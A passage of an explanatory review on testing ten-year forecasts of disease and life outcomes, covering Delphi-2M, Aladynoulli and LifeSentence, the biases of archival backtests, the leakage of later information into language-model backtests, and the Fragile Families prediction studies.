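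| Test | New people? | Years after the training data? | Outcomes scored | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out British volunteers | Yes | No | The next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same, with the last ten years of records removed | Yes | No | Diagnoses at least ten years off | 0.70 |
| British volunteers at a later date | Mostly not | Yes | July 2021 to July 2022 | 0.69 |
| Danish residents | Yes | No | 2017 | 0.67 |

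None of these tests checks ten-year predictions against outcomes from after the training period. The Danish outcomes date from before the British training data ends, so that test shows how well the model works in another country, but not how well it forecasts a period after its training data. The result is still encouraging, because the AUC was only 0.02 lower even though the Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or body mass. The model also did well on mostly the same diseases in both countries.

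Researchers could also run a stricter test on the same archive. UK Biobank finished recruiting in 2010, so they could train a model like Delphi-2M on records up to that year and score its simulations against records from the next ten years.

Shmatko and colleagues also compared Delphi-2M with established scores, including QRISK3 and Framingham. It ranked people's risk of cardiovascular disease about as well as these scores did, and their risk of death better than existing scores for death did. They used the British test from 2021–22 for this comparison, but QRISK3 and Framingham predict ten-year risk, so it is still unknown which model is better over ten years. A single blood test, HbA1c, which measures long-term blood sugar, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

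The model received everything up to age 60 for about 63,600 held-out people and simulated one future for each person. Across the group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the real ones. The model also reproduced the differences between smokers and non-smokers, between heavier and lighter people, and between people with high and low estimated risks. This is the closest the paper comes to a ten-year calibration test, because its calibration plots compare yearly rates.

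The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct. After twenty years, less than 14% were, compared with 12–13% for simulations that used only age and sex. A person's whole medical history therefore added four or five percentage points to accuracy at the start and at most two by the end. Using one simulated future per person lowers the scores, since even a perfect model would simulate a heart attack for only one in ten of the people with a 10% risk, but it presumably lowers the age-and-sex figure as well.

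The comparison also included only people with disease records both before and after the age of 60. A doctor making forecasts for 60-year-olds couldn't select patients this way, because their later diagnoses wouldn't be known yet. The test left out anyone who had no new diagnoses after 60, so it can't show whether the model predicts too much illness for people who stay healthy.

### Van de Wiel's objections

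In his post for VVSOR, Mark van de Wiel praises the handling of the data and the Danish test but calls the 0.76 figure "pretty useless". He argues that what matters to a healthy person is when the next event will come. He also thinks the padding events improve the model's performance for healthy people by giving it something fake to predict.

Predicting padding events doesn't raise the published AUCs, because each one concerns a single disease and compares people who got that diagnosis with others of the same sex and similar age. Padding may still influence what the model learns, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Shmatko and colleagues write in the main text that the quantity optimised in training excludes padding events, but they include them in the methods section.

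Van de Wiel is right that predicting the next event can be easy. Shmatko and colleagues accept that the next diagnosis often follows an acute illness by a few weeks or months. The AUC for death as the next event is 0.97, and one of their examples suggests why. A diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised one patient's predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. Ranking that patient's risk of death above that of other people the same age takes little foresight, and it doesn't help predict who will die in ten years' time.

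Shmatko and colleagues partly answer his question about the ten-year figure in their methods section. They started from people who had received a diagnosis and removed all records from the ten years before it. Because the records contain only first diagnoses, someone who already had diabetes couldn't count as a new case. The 0.70 therefore measures performance on the harder of van de Wiel's two tasks, predicting who will develop the disease after ten years or more. It remains unclear whether the comparison group could include people who had died or already had the disease.

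But this calculation also differs from real forecasting because it starts with the diagnoses and works backwards. Nobody fixed a date, made a forecast for everyone alive on it and followed them all for ten years, so the calculation didn't have to account for people who died or left the records. It also only ranks people by their predicted rate at the earlier time, so it doesn't check calibration.

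Van de Wiel's other main objection is that Delphi-2M doesn't tell a person how uncertain the forecast is. This is correct, because the paper doesn't show how much a person's predicted risk would change with another training sample or another reasonable model. Shmatko and colleagues retrained Delphi-2M on four different splits of the data to check that the method was reproducible, but similar overall scores wouldn't show that each person's predicted risk stayed the same. The paper's intervals are for the AUCs, and van de Wiel suspects that even those are too narrow.

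He concludes that the model is more useful to insurers and health planners than to doctors or patients, because errors about individuals partly cancel out over large groups. The simulations from age 60 support this, since they were accurate for groups but only slightly better than predictions based on age and sex for individuals.

### Patterns that come from how the data were collected

UK Biobank accepted only living people, most of them between 40 and 70, but their records go back to birth, so nobody in the data dies in about the first four decades of life. As a result, the model's death rates are too low at those ages and jump at the age of recruitment. Its rates for cancers and other diseases that often kill are affected too, because people who had already died of them couldn't volunteer. There are also few records of people over 80, and Shmatko and colleagues don't consider the model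 reliable for that age group.

The volunteers' smoking, drinking and body mass entered the records when they joined, which is also when deaths start to appear. The model could therefore have learned to associate the recording of these details with a higher risk of death. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the entries to random points between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. That creates a different problem for a test on archived records, because a smoking habit recorded at 55 might now appear at 40 and contribute to a forecast made at 45. If the researchers also moved the entries in the test data, some forecasts used information from the person's future.

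The model also learned from gaps in the records. The diagnoses come from questionnaires, family doctors, hospitals and registers, but not every source was available for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates are on average ten times higher in people who have other hospital records. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. The rest reflects whose hospital records reached UK Biobank. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, for example, and the model predicts eight times as much septicaemia for people with any hospital data.

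A test on held-out volunteers can't detect this, because their records have the same gaps and the same shortcut works for them. The Danish test is more informative because its diagnoses came from two registers that cover the whole country, one of hospital patients and one of causes of death, so gaps in a person's sources couldn't have helped the model much. Since the AUC fell by only 0.02, most of the model's ability to rank people a year or two ahead is probably real.

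### How much of a score comes from the first year

Aladynoulli, the newer multi-disease model, adds genetic data. It covers 348 diseases, and its developers applied it to more than 683,000 records from one British and two American collections, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. It represents each person as a mixture of 21 "signatures", or groups of diseases that tend to occur together. To estimate a person's risk of a disease, it averages the disease's probability under each signature, weighted by the person's current share of that signature.

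The developers forecast each person's future using only what was known when that person joined the study. But they had learned the signatures from complete patient histories, according to their guide *Reviewer Response Analyses*. *Aladynoulli Documentation* describes a complete separation between the people used for training and for testing. This is therefore another split by person, and the model's training data included how the following years turned out for other people.

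*Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data*, an announcement from Dana-Farber, one of the institutes behind the model, describes the model's predictions as "very accurate". The table gives more detailed results for people in UK Biobank, taken from two of the developers' published notebooks, *R1 Q9: AUC Comparisons with External Benchmarks* and *R2: Comprehensive Washout Approaches Comparison*.

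| AUC | One-year forecast | The same after a one-year gap | Ten-year forecast | Ten-year forecast without the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Bowel cancer | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Breast cancer | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Crohn's disease | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Average of 28 diseases | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy happens in the first year, since the average AUC is as low after a one-year gap as it is for the ten-year forecast. The same early loss may explain why Delphi-2M's AUC was 0.69 after a one-year gap and 0.70 after a ten-year gap.

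The developers had to explain this drop to a reviewer, who pointed out that the recorded date of a diagnosis can be much later than the real one. If a patient is already having tests for Crohn's disease, a model may seem to predict a diagnosis that doctors are already close to making. In *R2: Temporal Accuracy / Leakage*, the developers argue that the drop mostly reflects the loss of recent information. They note that leaving out the first year hardly changes the ten-year results, and conclude that diagnoses already under way are not a major concern.

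That conclusion is fair for the ten-year scores, but it doesn't extend to the one-year scores. Of the 9,024 women who developed breast cancer within ten years, only 676 (7.5%) did so in the first year. If the model's AUC for these women is 0.78, its AUC for the other 92.5% must be about 0.53 to give an overall AUC of 0.55, and 0.53 is what the developers found when they left out the first year. A group this small can't raise the ten-year score by much, even if its score comes entirely from diagnoses that were already under way. The ten-year figures are therefore more reliable, and for breast cancer they are close to chance. The Gail model, a much older questionnaire-based score, reached 0.54.

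The result for cardiovascular disease is better. Among almost 400,000 people, 34,704 of whom had an event within ten years, Aladynoulli's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for QRISK3 and 0.68 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. Part of Aladynoulli's AUC comes from age differences. Among people aged 39 to 50, it was 0.65, according to *R1 Q10: Age-Specific Discrimination*. The same notebook shows that the main ten-year results rank people by their one-year score. Without ten-year probabilities, these results can't be used to check calibration.

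The developers also report that the model beats a reference forecast based on age and sex "across all diseases", by 0.065 on average, but in their own results it did so for only 23 of the 28. The reference also looks too weak. Its AUC was 0.52 for stroke and 0.53 for Parkinson's disease, although both are far more common at 70 than at 40. A reference that used age properly should have ranked people much better, so the true gain is probably smaller.

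### Whole lives as text

Some archives cover much more than health. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with yearly data from 1984 to 2020. The researchers wrote out each life as a list of events in ordinary words, such as starting an apprenticeship, marrying, having a child, developing high blood pressure and retiring. They trained an existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, to continue the list. When the model had to predict all the remaining events, the period it had to cover averaged 23 years.

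The language model predicted the right type of next event in 61.6% of cases, and both the type and the person's age in 35.3%. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so the language model's main advantage was in timing. The language model correctly predicted death as the next event in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost.

For the longer forecasts, Liu and colleagues divided the number of event types that appeared in both the forecast and the person's actual life by the number that appeared in either. If the model predicts a marriage, a child and retirement, and the person has a marriage, a child and a divorce, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The average score was 0.63. This measure ignores when the events happen and how often, so a divorce predicted twenty years too early still counts as a match. The model's predictions of when a particular kind of event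 would next happen were wrong by 4.2 years on average.

The study split the data at random by person, with 52,485 people for training and 13,121 for testing. Both groups lived in Germany through the same years, so the model could learn from the first group when each generation tended to marry, change jobs and retire, and then apply this to the second. The language model had also been trained on a great deal of text about those decades before the study began. Someone making a forecast in 1997 for the next 23 years would have had neither advantage.

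Two choices in preparing the data make the task easier still. The study includes only people with at least ten recorded life events, and nobody could have known in advance whether a 20-year-old would meet that condition. People who died young or soon left the survey are therefore more likely to be missing. Liu and colleagues also entered retirement at age 67 for anyone without an earlier retirement in the records, so predicting retirement for those people means learning the researchers' own rule.

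LifeSentence produces one future for each person and attaches no probabilities to it, so its forecasts can be checked for accuracy but not for calibration. Liu and colleagues consider calibrated uncertainty essential before anyone uses such a model for individual people.

### Old images, essays and samples

Medical records show what doctors noticed and wrote down. Some archives hold the original material instead, and a new model can find things in it that nobody looked for at the time.

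Researchers use stored mammograms, for example, to test models of ten-year breast cancer risk. Mammograms are promising because diagnoses and genes predict breast cancer poorly, as Aladynoulli's AUC of 0.55 shows. But an old mammogram may already show a small tumour that the radiologist missed. Detecting that tumour is useful but different from forecasting a cancer. A single AUC for the whole ten years combines detection and forecasting, so a study should also report the result for cancers that appeared several years after the image.

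Childhood essays can be used in the same way to test predictions about education. Wolfram (2025) used language models to read essays that children in the British 1958 birth cohort wrote at the age of 11. Later events can't have changed what the children wrote. Because the whole class wrote an essay, the test is also less affected by sicker people having fuller records. But these children went through the schools of the 1960s and 1970s, when far fewer people went to university. Even if a model ranks them well, the probabilities it gives for going to university could be much too low for children who are 11 today.

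A new model could analyse stored blood or tissue samples from old randomised trials and forecast each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. Researchers could then check both kinds of forecast against the treated and untreated groups, which were alike at the start because the treatment was assigned by chance. Most other archives lack such groups because doctors gave the treatment to the patients they thought needed it.

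### What archives cannot show

Starting forecasts before an archive recruited its volunteers lengthens the horizon but biases the test, because people who died before recruitment are missing. UK Biobank has some records from its volunteers' thirties, so a researcher could make forecasts as of 1985 and follow people for 35 years, but everyone in the data survived until at least 2006. If 100 people had a serious disease in 1985 and 40 of them died of it before recruitment began, the archive can contain only the other 60, and it would show no deaths in the first two decades. A model that correctly predicted those deaths would appear to greatly overestimate the risk of death. National registers, like the Danish ones, avoid this because people don't have to survive and volunteer to be in them.

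Archived outcomes also reflect the medicine of their time. In the English study by Pate and colleagues, cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year. If that continued, the risk for the same kind of person would fall by a third in ten years, and a model perfectly calibrated for the old decade would predict 1.5 times as many events as happened in the new one. Archived records can't include measurements that didn't exist yet, so a model that relies on a sensor first sold in 2026 can't be tested on a ten-year archive before 2036.

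The people who design these tests can see the outcomes when they choose the diseases, the age range, the length of the gap and the reference forecast, and they can try several versions of the model. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that all have a true AUC of 0.70, and chance moves each result by about 0.01. The best version will typically score about 0.72 by chance alone. Aladynoulli's developers tried four ways of leaving a gap and published all four, which lets readers see how much the choice matters. A stronger safeguard is for another organisation to withhold the outcomes until the team has handed over its final model and forecasts.

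## Backtests of language models that may already know the outcome

Withholding the outcomes stops a research team from tuning its model to them, but a language model may have already learned about them. Suppose researchers backtest a current assistant by giving it a person's records up to January 2012 and asking what will happen to that person by January 2022. The assistant's training text covers that whole decade, including the pandemic, new treatments and medical research. Researchers call it leakage when information from after the forecast date reaches the system and inflates its score.

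The team behind Delphi-2M could choose which years its model learned from. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for ChatGPT or Claude.

### How later information gets in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how information about outcomes can leak into a backtest through the choice of questions, search results and unreliable training cutoffs.

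The choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a visitor from 2035 asked whether anyone would find alien life before 2040 and offered to grade the answer immediately, the answer would have to be yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040. A test that keeps only questions with known answers gives the same clue when a question's deadline is still in the future. One collection included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that collection, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from their inclusion.

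The same thing can happen in a study of patients. If researchers make forecasts as of 2018 and keep only the people whose ten-year outcome is already known in 2026, they include a man who had a heart attack in 2021 but not a man who is still healthy, whose ten years end in 2028. Everyone they keep has had a heart attack or died. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by now. For ten-year forecasts, this means including only people whose ten years are over, whatever happened to them.

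Questions written after the event can also hint at the outcome. One collection included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. In a medical backtest, asking about Crohn's disease only for people whose later records contain it would likewise hint at the diagnosis. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the same diseases for everyone.

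Search results can leak later information even with a date filter, because websites update old pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages using present-day knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. *TEMPO* (2026) found that adding date-filtered search often increased leakage in stock forecasts, because it brought up closely related news that contained later information.

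*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added a second program to remove search results containing later information, but about 1.4% of the remaining results still contained some. Each forecast could use up to 20 results. If the leaks were spread evenly, almost a quarter of the forecasts that used all 20 would have included at least one. In a backtest on personal records, researchers can turn search off, but they are then testing an assistant without a tool it would normally have.

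A model's training data supposedly contain nothing from after its training cutoff. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, its answer gave no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. But developers sometimes add newer data in the last stages of training, or put recent facts into an assistant's standing instructions. It is therefore safer to test a model on events after its release date than on events after its stated cutoff, as long as those instructions don't change later.

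A model's stated cutoff can also be later than its newest training data on a subject. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents from the committee that sets US interest rates. The latest ones were from November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. A model can therefore have different cutoffs for different subjects, and nobody seems to have published a cutoff for medical text.

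### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff doesn't work

A common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and the difference can be large. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to forecast events without search, and it was right 69.2% of the time. When they removed every question that opened before the model's training cutoff, its accuracy fell to 52.7%.

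In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that memory doesn't account for the whole difference between a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. They divide a backtest score into three parts. Skill is what the test is supposed to measure. Leakage is memorised information about the outcome. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close the event is to the cutoff. For example, a model trained up to December 2025 has more information about an election in February 2026 than about one in late 2027, because its training data includes the candidates and recent polls. Leakage and recency can both make scores worse for events after the cutoff than for events before it.

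Zhang and Stadie showed how misleading this can be by testing five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score (measured relative to the forecasts of human crowds), so the usual check would have wrongly flagged them for leakage.

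A backtest can be contaminated even if the model scores equally well on events before and after its training cutoff, because leakage can hide the fact that the model would otherwise have done worse on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie prove that the size of the leak can't be determined from forecasts and outcomes alone. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its score without leakage could have been anything from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

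### Why a small leak matters

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial leak improves a score. They assume that leaked information moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error. The Brier score squares errors, so it falls to (1 − *w*)² times its honest value, and the gain is

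honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*)

With *w* = 1, the model reproduces the outcome and has no error. With *w* = 0.5, the factor *w*(2 − *w*) is 0.75, so a model that uses half of the leaked signal gets 75% of the full benefit, and one that uses 30% of it gets 51%.

The table applies this to two people who would each get a heart attack forecast of 12% without leakage, assuming the model uses half of the leaked signal.

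| | Has a heart attack | Has no heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the leak | 56% | 6% |
| Honest Brier score | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| Brier score with the leak | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| Gain | 0.581 | 0.011 |

If 12 of 100 such people have heart attacks, those 12 account for 88% of the total gain. Most of the inflation in the score comes from cases that would have surprised a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes, so the share of questions affected by leakage is a poor guide to how much the score is inflated.

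Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The two sets of documents were the same except that one included the outcomes. Training on one document per question improved the Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes by about 0.01, and training on 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted these gains well for most levels of difficulty but overestimated them for the hardest questions, where the model learned less of the leaked information.

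### Two ways to measure the leak

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose using either a known cutoff date or a second model.

When the cutoff is known, researchers can run a jump test, which compares a model's scores on questions settled shortly before and shortly after that date. They treat a sudden worsening as leakage, because memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should change gradually over time. In the experiment with the two Qwen copies, the score of the copy that had seen outcomes jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy.

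The second model is a matched control, and it must not have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.06 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the control's is 0.04 better. The control's 0.04 can't come from memory, so only the tested model's extra 0.02 counts as leakage.

This works only if recent knowledge helps both models equally. A much weaker control may gain little from it, so too much of the tested model's advantage would look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a newer Qwen model when they used GPT-5 as the control. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

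The results for leading models are mixed. Five models that appeared to have leakage in the simple comparison showed no significant leakage against a matched control. In a jump test, GPT-5.5's performance worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The negative results rule out only large leaks, because the matched tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

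### What could leak about a private person

These tests used questions about public events. No published study seems to have measured leakage in ten-year forecasts about private individuals, so judgments about how much it matters there rest largely on reasoning.

A private person's diagnoses are rarely in a model's training text, because hospital records aren't on the public web. Open datasets are an exception. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several well-known tables, including the Titanic passenger list, which has one row per person. The models' predictions on these tables got worse when the researchers changed how the data looked, but their predictions on tables they hadn't seen before did not. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested forecasts of basketball players' salaries, but those players are public figures whose salaries are reported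 in the news.

For most patients, the leak is more likely to be knowledge about the population than about the individual. For example, a forecaster in 2012 would have had to guess whether the decline in cardiovascular disease that Pate and colleagues found in England would continue, but a current model may have learned the answer. It may also have learned which new drugs worked and how many people of each age died in the pandemic.

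Published findings about the same group of people can leak too. A model trained on the many papers about UK Biobank volunteers, including the one on Delphi-2M, has learned which traits predicted disease in the people it is asked about. The same problem arises with LifeSentence's German households and the age-11 essays from the 1958 British cohort. This leak could improve both the model's ranking of individuals and its average forecast.

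Zhang and Stadie's experiment shows that a model can pick up a general rate from other people's questions. In the documents that included outcomes, 83% of the answers were "no". The model trained on them started to lean towards "no", even on later questions whose answers it had never seen.

Leaked knowledge of a population trend could make a model look well calibrated while barely changing its Brier score. In the earlier example of a heart attack risk that fell from 10% to 7%, a model that had learned about the fall would have a perfect observed-to-expected ratio, but its Brier score would improve by only 0.0009. That is about a fiftieth of the smallest leak that Zhang and Stadie's matched tests could reliably detect. A test for this kind of leak should compare the models' average forecasts as well as their scores.

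The jump test also has a problem with long horizons. If a model's training data end in December 2025, a ten-year forecast due in November 2025 falls before the cutoff and one due in January 2026 falls after it. But the model has information about all of the first decade and about 119 of the 120 months in the second. Its knowledge of trends and treatments hardly changes at the cutoff, so the test would show no jump even if the leak were large. A clean ten-year backtest needs a model whose cutoff precedes the forecast date. Chi and colleagues apply this stricter rule by removing questions that opened before the cutoff, even if the answer came later.

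Leakage doesn't guarantee good forecasts. GPT-5.6-Sol tended to underestimate cancer patients' survival, even though its training text probably included survival statistics from the years in question.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to act as if it were 2012. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then asked about events after that date. Some of the events came before every model's real knowledge cutoff, and the others came after it. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

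The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because political events get more coverage. Harder questions in the later group could explain part of the remaining gap. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a training cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have memorised.

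A model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it followed the instruction to ignore later events. Models built for extended reasoning mentioned such events in only about 1% of cases, slightly less often than other models, but had larger gaps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that leakage can occur even when the reasoning contains no later facts. In a health forecast, for example, a model can raise its estimate of an 80-year-old's risk of dying between 2012 and 2022 because of the pandemic without mentioning it.

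Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested whether a model follows an imaginary knowledge cutoff more easily when the cutoff is further from the event. They set cutoffs up to nine years before a historical event and asked a Llama model whether the event had ever happened. The correct answer was always "no". With a simple instruction, the model answered correctly 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. *ExAnte* (2025) likewise found the most leakage for events close to the cutoff. Asai and colleagues raised success to about 90% at every distance by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates.

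But those questions named the event that the model was supposed to forget. Asai and colleagues also used questions that didn't name later events but whose answers depended on them, which is closer to a health forecast. On these, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the imaginary date 51% of the time with the simple instruction and 66% with the improved one. Asking it to think step by step reduced its accuracy to 25%.

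Training a model to stay within a date limit works better than instructing it to. *TEMPO* used such training to reduce leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The method still starts from a model that has learned the later facts, and researchers would need access to the model's weights to use it.

### Models trained only on older text

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text that existed before the forecast date. Several groups have trained series of such models, with one for each year.

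| Family | Cutoffs | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1999–2024 | About 1.5 billion parameters |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Point-in-time models by Kelly and colleagues | 2013–2024 | 4 billion parameters |

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested ChronoGPT-Instruct by asking for the names of US presidents. No version correctly named a president elected after its training cutoff. This is limited evidence that no later information leaked into the training data, because many versions also failed to name presidents they should have known. Even the 2024 version answered "George W." instead of Barack Obama for the president who took office in 2009. A model that fails to repeat facts from before its cutoff could also have seen later facts and fail to repeat those.

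In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web pages selected by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been written much earlier, but it can't contain anything from 2016. They also needed examples to teach the models to answer questions, and current AI systems usually write such examples. To keep out modern knowledge, they allowed the examples to use only words from the original web page and a short list of words such as "the" and "and". Each model's ability to predict text changed at its cutoff year, which suggests that this worked.

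Later text is harder to keep out of models trained on historical documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on books and other documents from 1700 to 1913, and asked it about 1,168 later events. No version of the model correctly described and dated more than 0.1% of them, or more than 0.6% if the year didn't have to be right. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library catalogue listed these under the year they began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

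The leakage rate is low partly because the model has poor recall overall. The best version correctly described and dated only 6.2% of events from before 1913. Talkie-1930, a larger historical model with a 1930 cutoff, did so for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, but it could also name the US president in 1936. The same cataloguing error could affect medical archives, because a journal founded in 1990 might still be publishing in 2026.

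### What a weaker model can stand in for

Clean models are much less capable than current assistants. When He and colleagues compared ChronoGPT-Instruct with a small Qwen model from 2024, an automated judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers only 12.6–16.8% of the time, depending on the version. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues narrowed the gap with more data and larger models (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). Their 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size.

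Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. That is roughly true for their tests of everyday reasoning, but on easy school science questions their model scored 54% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 82%, a worrying gap for medical forecasts. That Gemma model is itself far weaker than a current leading assistant. The point-in-time models can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, so a long medical history wouldn't fit.

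He and colleagues describe their models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy. If a weak model ranks patients well without any leakage, a stronger model could probably do so too. This argument doesn't apply to calibration, because a more capable model can still give risks that are consistently too high or too low. A good result from a small 2015 model is therefore weak evidence that a 12% risk from a current assistant is accurate.

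Three versions in each yearly family, with cutoffs at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, allow a completed ten-year test that starts right after the cutoff. ChronoGPT-Instruct also has versions with cutoffs going back to 1999. No ordinary assistant has an early enough cutoff. Even GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019 and far too weak to be useful here, won't have ten years of later outcomes until 2029. Historical models such as Talkie-1930 have early enough cutoffs, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes Talkie-1930 as too weak to forecast reliably, and the model's medical knowledge is almost a century old.

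Researchers might try to measure how forecasts improve from weaker to stronger clean models and extend the trend to current assistants. They would need a common scale of capability that covers both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence used to predict AI progress, which is too sparse to provide that scale. Only seven of 62 AI systems had both an estimate of training compute and a measurement of how long a task they could complete. None of the closed 2026 models in the audit had a published estimate of training compute. About 73% of the main quantitative results came from one organisation, METR. The audit covers forecasts about AI, not forecasts made by AI, but any extrapolation from small clean models to current assistants would run into the same gaps.

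The yearly families are more useful for measuring leakage. *Time Machine GPT* (2024), an earlier project with dated models, suggested comparing models trained on text from after the predicted period with models that weren't. Yan and colleagues did this for stock prices. They used DatedGPT to classify headlines as good or bad news for a company, and measured how well those classifications predicted the next day's return. The link was about a sixth stronger for the 2024 version than for versions trained only up to the year before each headline. Kelly and colleagues found no benefit from later text in their stock portfolios, so the effect depends on the task.

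A similar study could give the 2015 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT the same patients' records as of January 2016 and compare their ten-year forecasts. Because Yan and colleagues trained each version from scratch on about the same amount of text, any advantage for the 2024 version would come mostly from information about the later years. Larger models memorise more, so the result would probably understate the leakage in a current assistant.

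## Comparisons across many life outcomes

A model's score is easier to judge if we know what scores are possible. If nobody has ever predicted teenagers' school grades well, a model that seems to do so is either a breakthrough or had access to the grades it was meant to predict. Several research teams have measured how well the same data predict different parts of people's lives three to six years ahead. Predicting ten years ahead is probably harder.

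### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a 2017 competition based on a study of 4,242 American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each family, which researchers had collected through interviews, home visits and tests between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as unpaid bills, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

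The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is skill with the average as the reference forecast:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error when predicting the average)

A model's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no more accurate than predicting the average for every child, and below 0 if they are less accurate. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, an R² of 0.19 means that the typical error in a child's predicted grades was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average.

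A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and better than many others. It used the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity at the child's birth, plus a measurement at age nine of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and they all made large errors on the same few families.

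Real forecasting would have been harder still, because here the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of half the families before predicting the rest. The test therefore covered held-out people but not later years.

### 484 outcomes from the same study

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) covers every outcome the study recorded at age 15 that made sense to predict, 484 in all. They included eating breakfast, selling drugs, seizures and household income. The predictors were more than 15,000 variables from birth to age nine.

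For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, including simple regressions, decision trees and neural networks. With so many models, the best score on any one test is partly luck. The researchers dealt with this through nested cross-validation:

- They divided the families into five parts and set one part aside.
- They split the other four parts again, and used these smaller splits to train the models and choose the best one.
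- They tested only that model on the part they had set aside.
- They repeated this until each of the five parts had served as the test.

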